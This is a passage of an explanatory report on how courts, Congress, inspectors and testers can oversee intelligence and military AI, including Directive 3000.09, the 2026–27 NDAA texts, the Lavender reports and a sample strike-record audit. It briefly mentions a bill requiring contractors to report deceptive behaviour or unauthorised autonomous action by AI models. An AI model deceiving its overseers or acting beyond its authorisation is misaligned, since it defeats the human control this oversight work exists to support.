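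Deeks has modest hopes for the courts. She thinks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and approves surveillance, might question officials who rely on AI to justify a request. Patel doubts that the judges would ask about training data and error rates unless Congress made agencies disclose them. She also wants the court to examine AI in the Section 702 foreign surveillance programme, which targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024 without individual court orders. Congress has required officials to review the court's important opinions for release, so the public might learn something from its rulings on AI.

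Allies and companies would provide checks from outside the government. Allies that fight or share intelligence with the United States can see some of its systems and may refuse to cooperate if a system would breach their own laws. That gives them leverage, but they answer to their own voters and protect their own secrets. The CTIVD, for instance, left the sharing of bulk data with foreign services out of its 2026 report, although it had studied the subject before.

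Companies know more than allies about the models they sell. Patel doubts they will restrain the government, because they are promoting AI for national security and may misrepresent how well it works. Deeks told the Virginia panel that she, too, had become more pessimistic about the companies. NSPM-11 has since made it riskier for them to resist by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

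### Which remedies depend on the executive

Deeks also recommends a review process within the executive for high-risk AI, and openness about how agencies intend to use it. Both depend entirely on the president's goodwill. So did the 2024 framework, which was repealed by one sentence of a memorandum. Checks by government lawyers are almost as fragile. At the Virginia panel, Lederman said that intelligence staff now have to give the president what he wants or lose their jobs. Patel proposes that Congress protect internal overseers by guaranteeing their minimum staffing and letting them report directly to its committees, which is a better safeguard than asking agencies to value them.

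A framework statute or a reporting law needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Once enacted, it would also bind later presidents, but the executive would still write the reports and decide which systems counted as high-risk. A joint committee depends least on the president at the start, because the two chambers can create it by a resolution that he doesn't sign. It would then have to get its information from the same agencies that existing committees rely on.

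This list omits a right to search the agencies' systems, like the one the CTIVD uses. A reporting law that gave cleared congressional staff that right, and made funding conditional on it, would leave officials less room to choose what Congress sees. Deeks, however, said in the lecture Handrinos describes that Congress would probably keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced a larger change.

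## Can anyone outside the chain of command check military AI?

An airstrike is irreversible, unlike a secret model's wrong score for a traveller, which someone can still correct. Most people who review military AI also belong to the chain of command, the line of authority from the head of government down to the soldier who fires.

### What combat adds to secrecy

Some decisions in war are too fast for an outsider to review beforehand. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the software of an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Other decisions are too numerous to review easily. If a model suggests 1,000 targets a day and an analyst spends five minutes on each, the work takes 83 hours, so an army must either use more than ten analysts on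 eight-hour shifts or check less carefully.

Armies also often don't know whom they have killed, because an analyst watching a video of rubble can't ask people at the site who was inside. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, while the American-led coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. A model trained on an army's strike reports will learn the army's mistakes about who was a fighter.

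Enemies change their behaviour once they know what a system detects. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial in which eight US marines tried to approach a system trained to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. Good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how a system performs a few months later.

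Records may not survive either. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any log it has not transmitted, and jamming can prevent transmission. Armies also lose records at home. In 2015 a Dutch airstrike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry believed its video of the strike was lost and did not find any footage until 2025, weeks after an independent commission had published its report.

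### Legal review before use

The earliest check is a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States and Israel have not, though the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules.

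A military lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. For an AI weapon, the answer to the last question depends on error rates, so the lawyer needs results from tests in conditions like those the army will fight in. The lawyer also has to decide when a retrained model counts as a new weapon. Software that only recommends targets may not be reviewed at all if a government decides that it is neither a weapon nor a "means or method of warfare".

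Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews or let outsiders take part. Few states are known to conduct these reviews systematically.

### Directive 3000.09

The current version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that this does not require a person to control each shot. A person can assess the surroundings and launch a weapon that then operates on its own.

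Everyone involved in approving such a weapon works in the Pentagon. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part both times. If there is an urgent military need, any of the approving officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review.

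Many systems never reach these officials. Weapons that fire only at targets an operator has selected are generally exempt from their review, as are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. A model that suggests names to an analyst, who passes them on for an airstrike, can therefore influence thousands of attacks without senior review.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump told the Pentagon to do so within 90 days and to review the text every year.

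### Independent testing

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a weapon in realistic conditions, against people playing an enemy who jams signals and sets up decoys. Each branch of the armed forces tests its own equipment but also wants its programmes to succeed, so in 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The director works in the Pentagon but outside the armed forces' commands, and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. A major weapons programme can't enter full production until the director has reported on its tests.

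This is the most independent technical check on American weapons, but it has limits. A cheap drone or a software update may not count as a major programme. By the 3/n rule, testers would also need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error to show that a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 times. Simulations can provide that many trials, but they include only the tricks their programmers thought of.

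### What Congress learns

Congress is outside the chain of command. It sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) and has used recent acts to find out how the Pentagon applies Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. Until the end of 2029, it must also report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

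Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon has 30 days to tell the committees in writing about any waiver. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and it must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends the waiver. An "urgent" waiver could therefore last for years with only one notice to the committees.

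Another part of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting model used by 60 analysts would not qualify, no matter how many strikes it influenced.

Congress can also withhold money to obtain evidence about particular attacks. After American airstrikes in the Caribbean in 2025, the 2026 act withheld a substantial part of Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until lawmakers received the unedited videos. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was due to give the footage to the armed services committees on 17 December. A committee could demand a targeting log in the same way, although this dispute was not about AI. The Senate's bill for 2027 contains many more such travel restrictions, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*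 (2026).

### Inquiries after a strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". Within two weeks, *The New York Times* used security camera footage and interviews to show that the driver of the targeted car was an aid worker who had been loading water containers. The Pentagon then admitted its mistake.

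The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and had access to the drone video and the people involved. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. The journalists could establish who had died, but only the inspector general, a serving officer, could examine why the crew had chosen that car. If a model had recommended the car, the journalists might not have known that the model existed.

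### The Senate's proposals

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would help investigators. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill would also create a new command for autonomous weapons, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

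Under the committee's text, weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. An investigator could use these records to examine why a system chose a target and whether anyone could have intervened, but she would also need a right to read them and a rule on how long units must keep them. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Under that version, the Pentagon would update its policy and include procedures to identify the commanders who authorise, supervise and end the use of force.

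The Senate text would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, whereas California's incident law mostly applies only after somebody has been hurt. The House Armed Services Committee's counterpart to the repository is a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

The Senate text bans outright the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". As Liang notes, it does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The quoted words also don't obviously cover a model that wrongly warns a president of an incoming attack, because the president would still decide whether to launch.

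A less noticed section of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a developer that does. They would have to report deceptive behaviour or unauthorised autonomous action by a model if it could materially affect national security or their contract. They would have 72 hours to report acute risks, and the secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

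None of this was law on 8 December 2026. In July the full Senate had voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 8 December the two chambers released versions that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate also wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government funded, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. All four main provisions (the targeting records, the means of intervention, the repository and the nuclear ban) were therefore unsettled. The committee's text also did not specify whether the Pentagon could keep waiving its reviews.

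### A new duty and a smaller office

The same Senate text would make the operational test office check that autonomous weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the administration's 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds. In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon.

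The office duplicates some of the armed forces' own testing because an outside check has to repeat some of the work to find out whether the first result was right, as the repeat measurements in Gujarat did. Suppose the office could pay for 300 independent trials of a drone before the cut and 100 afterwards. If the drone made no errors, 300 trials would rule out an error rate above about 1 per cent, while 100 would rule out only a rate above about 3 per cent. Congress could enact the new duty without giving the office the money to carry it out, because the NDAA sets policy and separate legislation provides the funding.

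### Lavender

The best-known account of AI in targeting concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He based the report on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

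According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. It marked up to 37,000 people as suspects, depending on the threshold. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the early weeks of the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

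If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A sample of 400 would put the 90 per cent figure within about three points. The meaning of "correct" is more uncertain, because the checkers presumably compared the names with the army's own intelligence. One officer said the training data included civil defence workers, who were employees of Hamas's government but not fighters.

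The army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to verify every target independently. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of AI at the army's intelligence Unit 8200 had described using machine learning to find unknown militants from the patterns of known ones. He also said people made the final decisions.

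The two accounts conflict mainly over how people used the list. An investigator could test both with these records:

- the threshold on each day, and who set it;
- the names in the accuracy check, and the evidence the checkers relied on;
- the definition of a militant in the training data;
- when each officer opened and closed a file, what she consulted and whether she rejected the name;
- any strike that followed, with the expected civilian deaths and the commander who approved it.

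The fourth item would be the most revealing. If officers rejected hardly any names and seldom opened the intelligence files, the army's claim of independent verification would be hard to believe. If they rejected a tenth of the names after reading the files, the six witnesses' experience might not have been typical. The army's own fact-finding body examines suspected violations and passes its findings to the army's chief lawyer. Israel's state comptroller, who reports to parliament, has the legal power to audit the army from outside.

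### The military case against heavier duties

Officers have good reasons to resist some of these demands. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles can't fill in a form for each one. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 applies this argument to the whole department, declaring that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A year-long review may also give an enemy time to get ahead.

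Records can also help the enemy. A captured log could show which signals a model treats as suspicious, and fighters might then pass their phones to civilians to mislead it. Commanders may hesitate to act if they expect an inspector to question every strike. Detailed rules can also become obsolete while the law stays the same.

The argument about speed is strongest against requiring approval before each shot. It is much weaker against automatic logging, which adds almost no delay, and against inspections months later. Its strength also depends on the type of attack. According to the officers in Abraham's report, the army tracked many of Lavender's targets until they entered their homes, so it had time to consult more than a list. A sensible rule could require review before firing for planned strikes but not for defence against incoming missiles.

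Because military AI logs can contain secrets, only carefully chosen people should read them. A unit can encrypt its logs, send them to a secure site when it has a connection, and let inspectors with clearance read them after the operation. Congress can also learn something useful from the unclassified waiver notices, which don't reveal how a weapon recognises its targets. Basumallik and colleagues suggest keeping rules up to date by having them expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them.

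Armies have their own reasons to want this evidence. The Patriot crew that killed allied airmen in 2003 might not have trusted its display if it had seen a record of earlier misclassifications. Providing the evidence would still burden armies, because small drones have limited power and storage, and some of the analysts who answer inspectors' questions would otherwise be working on the war.

### A strike record a year later

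Suppose an army uses a model that scores vehicles from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to carry fighters. A year after a strike, an inspector with security clearance who reports to parliament opens the record.

| Field | Entry for strike 0417 | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and threshold | Version 5.1; refer above 80, lowered from 90 on 1 March by the brigade commander | Whether the old rule would have spared the vehicle |
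| Input | 38 minutes of drone video; a phone in the vehicle matched a list of fighters' numbers | Whether the stored input gives the same score |
| Source of the match | An informant supplied the number 11 months earlier | Whether anyone had confirmed it since |
| Output | Score of 86 at 02:14:06 on 12 March | Whether the model or a person first singled out the vehicle |
| Human review | Analyst 12 opened the file at 02:14:31 and approved it at 02:15:02 | How long she took and what she looked at |
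| Authorisation | Commander 3 approved at 02:19, expecting no civilian deaths | Who answers for the strike, and whether the rules required a lawyer |
| Attack | One missile, 02:21 | Whether the aircraft's flight log and the weapons store agree |
| Aftermath | Six minutes of video; four dead, recorded as fighters | What evidence supports the word "fighters" |
| Later information | In June an aid organisation reported that the dead were farm workers | Whether the army reopened the case |

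The army sent the root hash of that night's log to parliament's audit office at 03:00, so the inspector can tell whether anyone has altered the log since. She reruns the model without the phone match, and the score falls from 86 to 47. An unconfirmed phone number from an informant had pushed the vehicle's score over the threshold. The analyst spent 31 seconds on a file that contained 38 minutes of video.

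She looks for unlogged strikes by comparing the log with the weapons store's records. If the store issued 212 missiles, took back none and reported none lost, but the log accounts for only 209, she can ask about the other three. This check is weaker than comparing the benefits agency's log with a bank's payments because the army keeps both records, though different units write them.

The inspector still doesn't know who the four people were. The phone's owner may have sold it, or may have been a fighter travelling with three farm workers. A reporter who reached the village might learn the victims' names in a day, but the inspector, who can read the file, may have no safe way to get there. Identifying the dead wouldn't settle whether the strike was lawful, because the law judges a commander by what he could reasonably have known at the time. The record also can't show what the analyst was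 thinking in those 31 seconds, and a single record is little evidence of how often the model is wrong. To estimate that, the inspector would need a random sample of strikes and reliable evidence about who died in each.
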